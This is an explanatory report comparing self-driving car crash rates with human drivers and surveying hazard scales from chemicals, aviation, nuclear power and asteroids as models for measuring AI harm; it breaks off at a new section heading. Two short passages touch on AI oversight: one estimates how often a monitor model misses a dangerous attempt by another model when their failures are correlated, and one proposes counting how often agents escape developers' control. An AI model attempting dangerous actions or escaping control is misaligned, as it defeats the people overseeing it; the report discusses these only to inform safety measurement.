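Self-driving cars are the one widely used AI product whose harm researchers can compare with a good base rate. Human drivers do the same job on the same streets, police have recorded their crashes for decades, and miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure.

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, collects crash reports under a Standing General Order first issued in June 2021. The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system*, such as the one in a driverless taxi, does all the driving, though often only in certain areas or conditions. *Level 2* driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time.

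### Which crashes companies must report

The version now in force is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road within five days of learning about it if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash resulted in any of the following:

- a death
- someone going to hospital for treatment
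- a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag going off in any of the vehicles
- a tow truck taking away any of the vehicles, if one of them had an automated driving system.

Companies must include less serious crashes involving an automated driving system in a monthly report if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that figure, they must still report a crash if their vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck something. The threshold therefore exempts mainly minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one, which are the least likely to reveal a software fault.

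Unlike the AI laws in California and the EU, the order doesn't require the AI to have caused the harm. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo taxi in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). If the taxi was driving itself, this is a reportable death, even though another car hit the man first. A similar rule for chatbots would flood a regulator with reports of coincidental harm. It works for cars because the 30-second window is short and because researchers can compare the total with the number of crashes human drivers have.

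Earlier versions of the order had shorter deadlines and lower thresholds. In 2021, according to FleetOwner, companies had 24 hours to notify NHTSA of the most serious crashes. A 2023 amendment introduced a five-day deadline for some less serious ones. Until June 2025, operators of automated driving systems had to report even trivial damage, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. The 2025 amendment ended the requirement to report many of these cases, along with Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow. Consumer Reports objected that the amendment did little about companies that fail to report crashes. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to extend the data collection.

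The new thresholds make raw counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police.

A bigger weakness, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, is that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. Readers therefore can't tell from the reports alone whose vehicles crash more often per mile. NHTSA also notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them.

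### Waymo's record at each level of harm

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were then adding more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026).

Researchers grade crashes by their worst result. *Any injury* covers every crash in which somebody reports being hurt, however slightly. *Airbag deployment* indicates a violent impact and doesn't depend on anyone's assessment of an injury. *Serious injury or worse* means the police recorded at least one person as incapacitated or killed. This level includes deaths because otherwise a car that turned serious injuries into deaths would seem safer.

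Waymo's researchers compared its cars with human drivers in a series of peer-reviewed papers. The first to use local human benchmarks covered 7.1 million miles, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. They divided the number of Waymos in crashes, taken from reports to NHTSA, by Waymo's driverless mileage. For human drivers, they divided the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the estimated miles driven in the same areas. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The table gives Waymo's results to June 2026, calculated by the same method.

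| Worst result of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The 3 serious crashes could be an undercount, because Waymo requests police reports only for crashes it described as serious or fatal in its own filings, and it leaves a case out if it can't get the report. If it had missed 3 more, the reduction would still be 90%.

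Evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo's website reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, based on having none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. In the IIHS study, most of Waymo's two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind. A driverless car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car in front.

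### How much depends on the human benchmark

Even the choice of unit can skew the comparison. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which comes to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Since researchers count every Waymo that crashes, 3.3 is the right human rate to use. Using 1.9 would make a fleet with an average record seem about 74% more dangerous than human drivers.

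People also don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so correcting the human injury rate means multiplying it by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it may be understating its advantage there.

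Waymo also excludes freeways from the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. It uses crash data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

As an independent check, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and excluded those too minor for a reasonable person to report, instead of raising the human figures to allow for unreported crashes. This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Their judgements were subjective, but the method doesn't rely on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported.

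In San Francisco, however, they found a reduction of only 35%. Comparing the two human benchmarks for injury crashes shows how uncertain the base rate is in that city. The middle column of the table shows the IIHS figures corrected for unreported crashes.

| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | IIHS benchmark | IIHS benchmark × 1.47 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
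| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The correction explains almost all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high. Geography probably explains much of the remaining gap, because the IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets its taxis use. Waymo's approach is reasonable, but it matters to the overall result because San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and about 59% of the injury crashes it says it has avoided. With the lower benchmark of 1.87 there, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82% to 71%, which is still large.

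Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one sample injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had people in it, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anybody in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. This is a good reply, because the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

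The tow-away criterion in NHTSA's order is a worse measure of severity than it seems. In Jang's data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. Damage alone would not explain this, because the automated vehicle is usually standing still when somebody hits it. Operators send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, perhaps because of a broken sensor. If every tow counts as severe, reversing crashes make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but if only tows of the other vehicle count, there are no serious reversing crashes. A sign of serious harm among humans can therefore produce false alarms when a regulator applies it to AI.

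Critics also object to using the average driver as the standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it far too low a bar, and Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo with drivers of recent car models, a somewhat higher standard. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

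### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

The US traffic death rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). An automated fleet with no deaths must drive about three times the average distance between deaths in human driving before we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 3/1.2 × 100 million, or 250 million miles. The often-cited figure of 275 million miles, from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), corresponds to a rate of 1.09.

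A single death would raise the required mileage from 250 million to about 395 million. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 12 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer by any amount. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 58 years.

But the national death rate is a poor benchmark for a city taxi, because it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved and includes rural roads and freeways. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

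Waymo has driven twice as far, and human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, but any deaths would have occurred in its 3 serious crashes. If all 3 were fatal, the difference from the human rate would not be statistically significant, since a fleet with the human rate would have a 15% chance of 3 or fewer fatal crashes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference in deaths. Human drivers would be in four or five fatal crashes over the distance Waymo now drives each year, so a large difference could become clear fairly soon.

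These totals combine many versions of the software, and a new version could be worse than the one before it. In three months, Waymo drives about 52 million miles and, at its usual rates, has about 35 injury crashes and 0.6 serious ones. If a bad update doubled both rates, the rise from 35 to 70 injury crashes would be obvious, but the rise from 0.6 to 1.2 serious ones would be too small to detect. Minor injuries can therefore give an early warning if the fault causes minor crashes as well as severe ones.

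### One crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise ended its driverless service that month. Teoh and colleagues list this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian as the two crashes that were enough to shut down whole programmes.

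The Cruise dragging counted as one serious-injury crash in the statistics. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in San Francisco are involved in one every 2.6 million miles, so a single case is weak evidence of whether Cruise was more dangerous than they are. But the dragging showed that the software could start moving the car again with a person under it, and the rest of the fleet used the same software. We learn much less about other drivers when one human driver makes a terrible mistake. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 for leaving the dragging out of its reports, an omission that gave regulators a reason to doubt what else the company had told them.

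Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video, isolated incident" (Smart Cities Dive). That is the right way to judge whether they are safer than human drivers overall, but a fleet can be much safer on average and still have a fault that its operator must fix. One such fault, clearly dangerous even without an injury rate, led to the June 2026 recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

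### What general-purpose AI lacks

Miles are a good measure of exposure because one mile of city driving is roughly as risky as another. Chatbots have no equivalent unit, since a request for a soup recipe and a conversation about suicide would each count as one chat. Car crashes also happen at a definite time and place, where sensors and often the police record them, whereas the harm from a conversation may appear months later in medical records the developer never sees.

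The human benchmark is even harder to replace for chatbots. Waymo's cars do a job that people were already doing on the same roads, and the police grade the injuries in both cases. There is no recorded injury rate for a group of humans doing what chatbots do, which is hold private conversations with a billion people.

Car crashes also rarely kill more than a few people, whereas the harm from general-purpose AI may be heavy-tailed. Driverless cars have some of this tail risk too, because a hacker or a faulty update could make thousands of them fail at once. Waymo's crash rate so far provides almost no evidence about that risk.

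Some narrower uses of AI are closer to driving. A hospital that uses software to recommend drug doses can count prescriptions, compare the software's error rate with that of its doctors, and grade injuries from both on the same scale. For other uses, regulators could at least collect exposure data from the start. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location. For AI agents, the equivalent might be tasks attempted and hours run, broken down by the kind of system the agent could access.

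## Hazard scales that tie severity to frequency

Researchers used human drivers as a benchmark for driverless cars. Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors lacked such a convenient benchmark, because the accidents they feared most had happened rarely or never. So they set limits on how often accidents could happen, with stricter limits for worse accidents.

Regulators still needed a reference point for setting these limits. Some used a risk that a government had already accepted, others an industry's accident record, and others the background risk that people face anyway.

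### Limits that tighten as the death toll rises

An *F–N curve* shows how often an activity is likely to kill at least a given number of people. *N* is the number of deaths, and *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* people or more. Suppose a chemical works could have three kinds of accident:

- a fire that kills 5 people, with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000
- an explosion that kills 60, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000
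- a cloud of toxic gas that kills 400, with a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000.

To find *F* for 50 deaths, an analyst adds up the yearly chances of every accident that would kill at least 50 people. Here those are the explosion and the gas cloud, so the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00002 = 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300 a year. Repeating the sum for other death tolls gives the whole curve. A regulator can then draw a limit on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it.

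In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed an early limit of this sort for nuclear reactors, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. He related the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine-131 it would release. Engineers can calculate a release more easily than a death toll, which also depends on the weather and how many people live downwind.

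Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) later set a limit in terms of deaths. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The chemical works in the example passes at 1 in 8,300, though its owner must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. If the explosion were twice as likely, the total frequency would be about 1 in 4,500 and the works would fail.

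HSE based this general criterion on a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

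The criterion also applies to one industrial activity at a time, such as a company's chemical plants on a single site, or a pipeline. If Britain had 100 of these, all at the limit, an accident at one of them would kill 50 or more people about once every 50 years. California's 50-person figure, by contrast, has no frequency attached.

HSE's criterion is a single point on the graph, so extending it to other death tolls means choosing a slope. The simplest slope makes the permitted frequency fall in proportion to the number of deaths. The Dutch limit is stricter and falls with the square of the death toll, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The table extends HSE's criterion using both slopes.

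| Deaths in one accident | Limit falls in proportion | Limit falls with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

The proportional limit treats 500 deaths in one accident as ten times as bad as 50. The Dutch slope adds an aversion to large accidents, so it treats 500 deaths as more than ten times as bad. Regulators have disagreed about how much of this aversion, if any, is justified.

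In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a small risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths from reactor accidents, which means raising each accident's death toll to the power of 1.2. An accident that kills 100 people then counts as about 250 deaths, while 100 accidents that kill one person each still count as 100.

Suppose a regulator can afford to fix only one of two plants. Each year, plant A has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would kill 10 people, and plant B has a 1 in 2,000 chance of one that would kill 100.

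| Weight given to *N* deaths in one accident | Plant A, yearly harm | Plant B, yearly harm | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | 0.10 | 0.05 | A |
| *N* to the power of 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.13 | A |
| *N* squared | 1.0 | 5.0 | B |

The regulator who squares the death toll fixes plant B and saves half as many lives on average. This is the main argument against strong aversion to large accidents, since someone who dies in a small accident loses as much as someone who dies in a large one.

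There are also good arguments for some aversion to large accidents. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals that could have treated the same number of patients over a year, and can destroy a community that would have recovered from separate losses. A death toll leaves out these harms, but they vary with the place and the kind of accident, and they don't imply that the tolerated frequency should fall with the square of the number of deaths. Estimates for rare, large accidents are also the least reliable, so a strict limit leaves room for error. That supports a safety margin, which a regulator could apply openly without treating a death in a large accident as worse than one in a small accident.

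HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, on the rules for major chemical hazards, quotes a principle that judgements about safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says its policy is not to force companies to reduce a purely societal risk, where the concern is the possible total number of deaths rather than the danger to any individual. Under this policy, companies should make the cheaper improvements voluntarily and can leave larger ones until the plant needs replacing.

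The slope matters most for heavy-tailed harm. Suppose accidents that kill 50 or more people happen once in 10,000 years, half as often as HSE allows, and their sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. Accidents that kill 500 or more will then happen about once in 316,000 years. This easily meets the proportional limit of once in 50,000 years but fails the squared limit of once in 500,000 years. If the tail exponent is below 2 and the power law continues far enough, any hazard will eventually fail a squared limit, however safe it looks at 50 deaths. A government that applied the Dutch slope to a heavy-tailed AI risk could therefore prohibit it solely because of the slope.

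To draw an F–N curve for a frontier model, a developer would need a list of the ways the model could kill people and a frequency for each. Engineers at a chemical plant can estimate these frequencies from the failure records of tanks, valves and pumps, but AI developers mostly can't. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that their estimates are largely qualitative and that any numbers often come from "expert consultation rather than historical data".

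Someone would also have to decide what counts as one activity. If 20 developers each kept the risk of an accident with 50 or more deaths exactly at HSE's limit, the combined risk would be 1 in 250 a year.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers work to a limit derived from experience. A *failure condition* is a dangerous state that one or more failures can put an aircraft in, such as the loss of all control over its flaps. A catastrophic failure condition must be so improbable that it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure to Britain's aviation authority and its work on certifying Concorde in the 1960s. The derivation has three steps:

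1. Severe accidents were happening about once in every million flight hours.
2. Officials roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them, or one in every 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Sharing the total equally among these gives one in a billion hours for each.

The third step, after Concorde, was to give each catastrophic failure condition an equal share of the total probability allowed, so that engineers could check the conditions one at a time. The Concorde standard had limited the total for all such conditions, but adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved onerous. The FAA first adopted the equal-share approach in 1982.

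The same circular sets a limit for each level of severity.

| Failure condition | Effect on passengers | Permitted frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

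This table sets the same limit for a failure that destroys an airliner with 100 people on board as for one that destroys an airliner with 400. An F–N limit would be stricter for the airliner with more people on board.

The derivation is crude because it assumes that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If it had 1,000, and each only just met the limit, system failures would cause a severe accident every million hours, which was the rate from all causes combined in the 1960s. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed to them, along with other design rules, have continued to be acceptably safe in service. It adds that the values are not targets for the accident rate, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

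Test flights can't practically confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two parts each fail once in 32,000 hours, and either one can keep the aircraft safe, multiplying their rates shows that both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This only works if the failures are independent. If the parts are two cables, for example, one fire could burn through both, so the FAA asks for separate studies of common causes. It also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, with very narrow exceptions.

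Assuming that failures are independent would be a particular problem for AI. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, and a second model that monitors it misses one attempt in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the monitor misses a dangerous attempt in one task in a million. But if both models were trained on the same data and the monitor misses half of the dangerous attempts, the figure is one in 2,000.

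Aviation's derivation needed an accident rate, an estimate of how many accidents the systems caused and a rough count of failure conditions. Driverless cars have the first two. General-purpose AI has no agreed accident rate, and nobody can list its failure conditions because users keep finding new uses for it. The probability of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of error even for pilots and maintenance crews, who are trying to keep the aircraft safe.

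The FAA's treatment of complex systems may be more useful to AI developers than its numerical probability limit. Engineers can't test every state of a highly integrated system, so the FAA accepts *development assurance*, a disciplined process for finding errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The process must be more rigorous when a malfunction would be more severe. Engineers therefore need a severity scale, but they don't have to estimate the probability of each software error. Frontier safety frameworks similarly require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, but AI developers don't have decades of accident records to show whether the process works, as aviation does.

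### A thousandth of the risk people already face

American regulators took nearly twenty years after Farmer's proposal to adopt numerical safety goals for reactors. They had no way to estimate accident frequencies for the main type of reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 increased pressure for explicit goals, and the NRC's advisory committee produced a trial set the following year.

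The committee used coal power as one of its reference points. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly a year's output from a large plant. For the same amount of electricity from a nuclear plant, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths, which matches the low end of the coal estimate, and a goal of fewer than two.

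The NRC's final policy of 1986 compared reactors with everything else that kills people. It has two numerical goals for people who live near a plant:

- their risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents
- their risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the first goal allows an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. If 20 in 10,000 die of cancer, the second allows 1 in 500,000. The base rates come from mortality statistics, but the 0.1% was a judgement about how small the added risk should be, and many in the nuclear industry argued for 1%.

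HSE makes a similar comparison for individuals. It treats a one in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable, partly because this is tiny beside the background risk, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but HSE points out that it saves many more through lighting, heating and life-support machines.

A limit set relative to background risk allows more deaths from causes that are already common. In the example above, the NRC's cancer goal is four times as loose as its accident goal because cancer kills four times as many people. If drug overdoses doubled the number of accidental deaths, the accident goal would become twice as loose even though no reactor had changed.

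The same rule would be very permissive for a chatbot with 1.2 billion users. About 108,000 suicides would be expected among them each year, so a limit of 0.1% would allow 108 extra deaths a year, far too few to detect in the totals. The NRC avoids this problem by calculating the risk from a model of the reactor instead of waiting to count deaths. For AI, the background mortality statistics are equally good, but there is no comparable model of how a chatbot causes harm.

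The advisory committee also wanted limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor. Its 1980 goal was no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years, with a separate limit on the probability that a melt would cause a large release. It doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that melts were much rarer than that, given sabotage, earthquakes and other complications. Many countries now rely mainly on the frequency of core damage. An AI equivalent might limit how often agents get out of their developers' control, and companies can count those events in tests before anyone is hurt.

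### The Palermo scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have an unusually clear measure of background risk, because asteroids have been hitting the Earth and Moon for billions of years and have left craters. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, used this record to define the Palermo scale. It compares the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth with the chance that any object will cause an equally large or larger impact before then:

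Palermo value = log₁₀ [*p* / (*f* × *T*)]

where *p* is the probability of the impact, *T* is the number of years until it would happen, and *f* is the background frequency of impacts with at least the same energy. They estimate that frequency as

*f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8) a year

where *E* is the energy in megatons of TNT. A value of 0 means that the asteroid is as threatening as the background, −2 means a hundredth as threatening, and +1 means ten times.

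A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose for weeks and reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that this was the highest impact probability the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8%, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

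The Palermo value for that day takes four steps, using ESA's probability:

1. *Speed.* The asteroid would approach at 13.26 km/s, according to a NASA table reproduced by R&D World. The Earth's gravity would raise this to √(13.26² + 11.18²) ≈ 17.3 km/s at impact.
2. *Energy.* A sphere 55 metres across with a typical density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimetre has a mass of about 226,000 tonnes. At 17.3 km/s, its energy is about 8.1 megatons.
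3. *Background.* The frequency of impacts at least that large is 0.03 × 8.1^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0056 a year, or one every 178 years. Over the 7.84 years until the possible impact, that comes to 0.044.
4. *Comparison.* The ratio is 0.028 / 0.044 ≈ 0.63, and its logarithm is −0.20.

This matches the peak of −0.20 in ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). At that peak, the risk from 2024 YR4 was therefore about 63% of the background risk. ESA called the case "not so unusual", since an object of that size should hit the Earth every few centuries. Astronomers know of fewer than 20,000 of the roughly half a million objects of about that size.

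The result is sensitive to the asteroid's size. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured 2024 YR4 at 60 metres across, give or take 7. At 67 metres, the Palermo value would have been almost exactly 0.

A risk below the background level can still be worth acting on. The 2.8% chance of an impact by 2024 YR4 came on top of the 4.4% chance from other objects, and the date of the possible impact was known. Governments could have planned a mission to deflect 2024 YR4 or evacuated the places at risk, but they can do neither for an asteroid that nobody has found. The Palermo scale measures how unusual a threat is and doesn't account for how much good a response would do.

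By 23 February, new observations had lowered the probability to 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's final notice (IAWN, 2025).

Chesley and colleagues used the average rate of impacts from all objects as their background because it stays almost constant, whereas the danger from undiscovered asteroids alone falls as astronomers find more of them. AI developers also have to choose a baseline, and their choices differ. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of June 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments of risk, while Meta looked for outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not already make possible.

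Some of the background data for an AI version of the Palermo scale already exists, such as records of wars and terrorist attacks. The other half of the ratio, the probability of the specific event, is harder to estimate. Astronomers calculate the probability of an impact from an object's orbit, and new observations bring it closer to 0 or 1. Nobody has an equivalent method for the probability that a particular model will help someone start a pandemic.

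### Why astronomers keep two scales

The public scale for the same threat, the Torino scale, combines an impact's probability and energy into a whole number from 0 (virtually no risk) to 10 (a certain global catastrophe). *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the asteroid reached level 3 in late January 2025, when its chance of impact passed 1%. Above 1%, NASA also had to notify other US agencies, and the warning network had to notify governments abroad.

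The two scales can rank asteroids in opposite orders, as ESA's list of past cases shows.

| Asteroid | Year of peak rating | Palermo value | Risk compared with background | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | 2004 | +1.07 | 11.7 times | 4 |
| 2002 NT7 | 2002 | +0.18 | 1.5 times | 1 |
| 2024 YR4 | 2025 | −0.20 | 0.63 times | 3 |
| 2011 SM68 | 2011 | −0.29 | 0.51 times | 1 |

2002 NT7 rated more than twice as threatening as 2024 YR4 on the Palermo scale, but two levels lower on the Torino scale. Chesley and colleagues had noted that the Torino scale plays down very large impacts and gives smaller ones more prominence than their expected damage justifies.

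They also objected that the Torino level is the same whether a possible impact is 90 days or 90 years away. With the same 2.8% probability, 2024 YR4 would have had a Palermo value of about +1.3 if the possible impact had been 90 days away and −1.3 if it had been 90 years away.

Whole-number levels also exaggerate small differences near the boundaries. When three monitoring centres first assessed the asteroid 2024 YR4, their probabilities were within 20% of each other, but two centres put it at level 1 and NASA's put it at level 0. An AI incident scale with five levels would have the same problem, and if a legal duty depended on the level, a company would have good reason to argue over a small difference.

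The Palermo scale avoids these faults for specialists. It is continuous, so they can use it to rank hundreds of objects and allocate telescope time. Chesley and colleagues suggested that values between −5 and −3 should interest only professionals, values above −2 were of moderate public interest, and anything above 0 should reach general public awareness. But they designed the scale for experts and thought the simpler Torino scale was better for the general public, who can understand "3 out of 10" more easily than a negative logarithm.

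Even the simple scale frightened people. Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* reported that the scale's creator, Richard Binzel of MIT, said warnings about very unlikely impacts had done "the opposite of what was intended". In 2005 astronomers rewrote the descriptions but kept the numbers. Levels 2 to 4 changed from "events meriting concern" to events "meriting attention by astronomers". The new wording makes clear to the public that, for most asteroids, astronomers are the ones who need to act.

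The change didn't stop dramatic coverage twenty years later. One news story quoted the calm official description of level 3 under the headline *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*.

Most asteroids that trigger Torino alerts miss the Earth, as they should if astronomers' probabilities are accurate. Of 100 asteroids with a 3% chance of impact, about 97 will miss. Level 1 alerts now happen two or three times a year, according to Borzych, and two new observatories will find about ten times as many objects near the Earth as current surveys do. If alerts grow in proportion, there will be 20 or 30 a year with no change in the danger. Better monitoring inflates counts of AI incidents in the same way.

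### One chart for every kind of emergency

The UK government's National Risk Register plots emergencies from floods to terrorist attacks on a single chart, by the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst case. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the top impact level, "catastrophic", means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. That death threshold is about 20 times California's casualty threshold and close to the "thousands" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions.

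If "tens of billions" means £20 billion, the Register implicitly equates one death with £20 million. That is far above HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million for the value of preventing a death, although HSE considered higher values appropriate for risks that people particularly dread.

Planners use the Register's chart to decide what to prepare for, so a severe pandemic belongs on it however intolerable it would be. The Register doesn't set a limit on risk. HSE can tell a chemical company to make its plant safer, but no regulator can set how often new strains of flu appear.

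To add an AI emergency, officials would need a plausible worst case and a rough estimate of its likelihood. They already make such estimates for terrorist attacks, where past frequencies are also a poor guide, so this is the easiest of these scales to extend to AI. Such grids have well-known flaws, and an AI risk could easily end up in the wrong likelihood band. The impact levels would still be useful on their own, because they don't depend on the cause. A blackout caused by an AI agent would get the same rating as an equally bad one caused by a storm.

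## Where hazard scales failed

Many well-known hazard scales have been used for decades, long enough for their faults to show. Some misled people during an emergency, and others misled the researchers and politicians who read the record afterwards. Nearly all of them could be reasonably defended, and some of the fixes created new problems.

### Rating the wind when water causes most deaths

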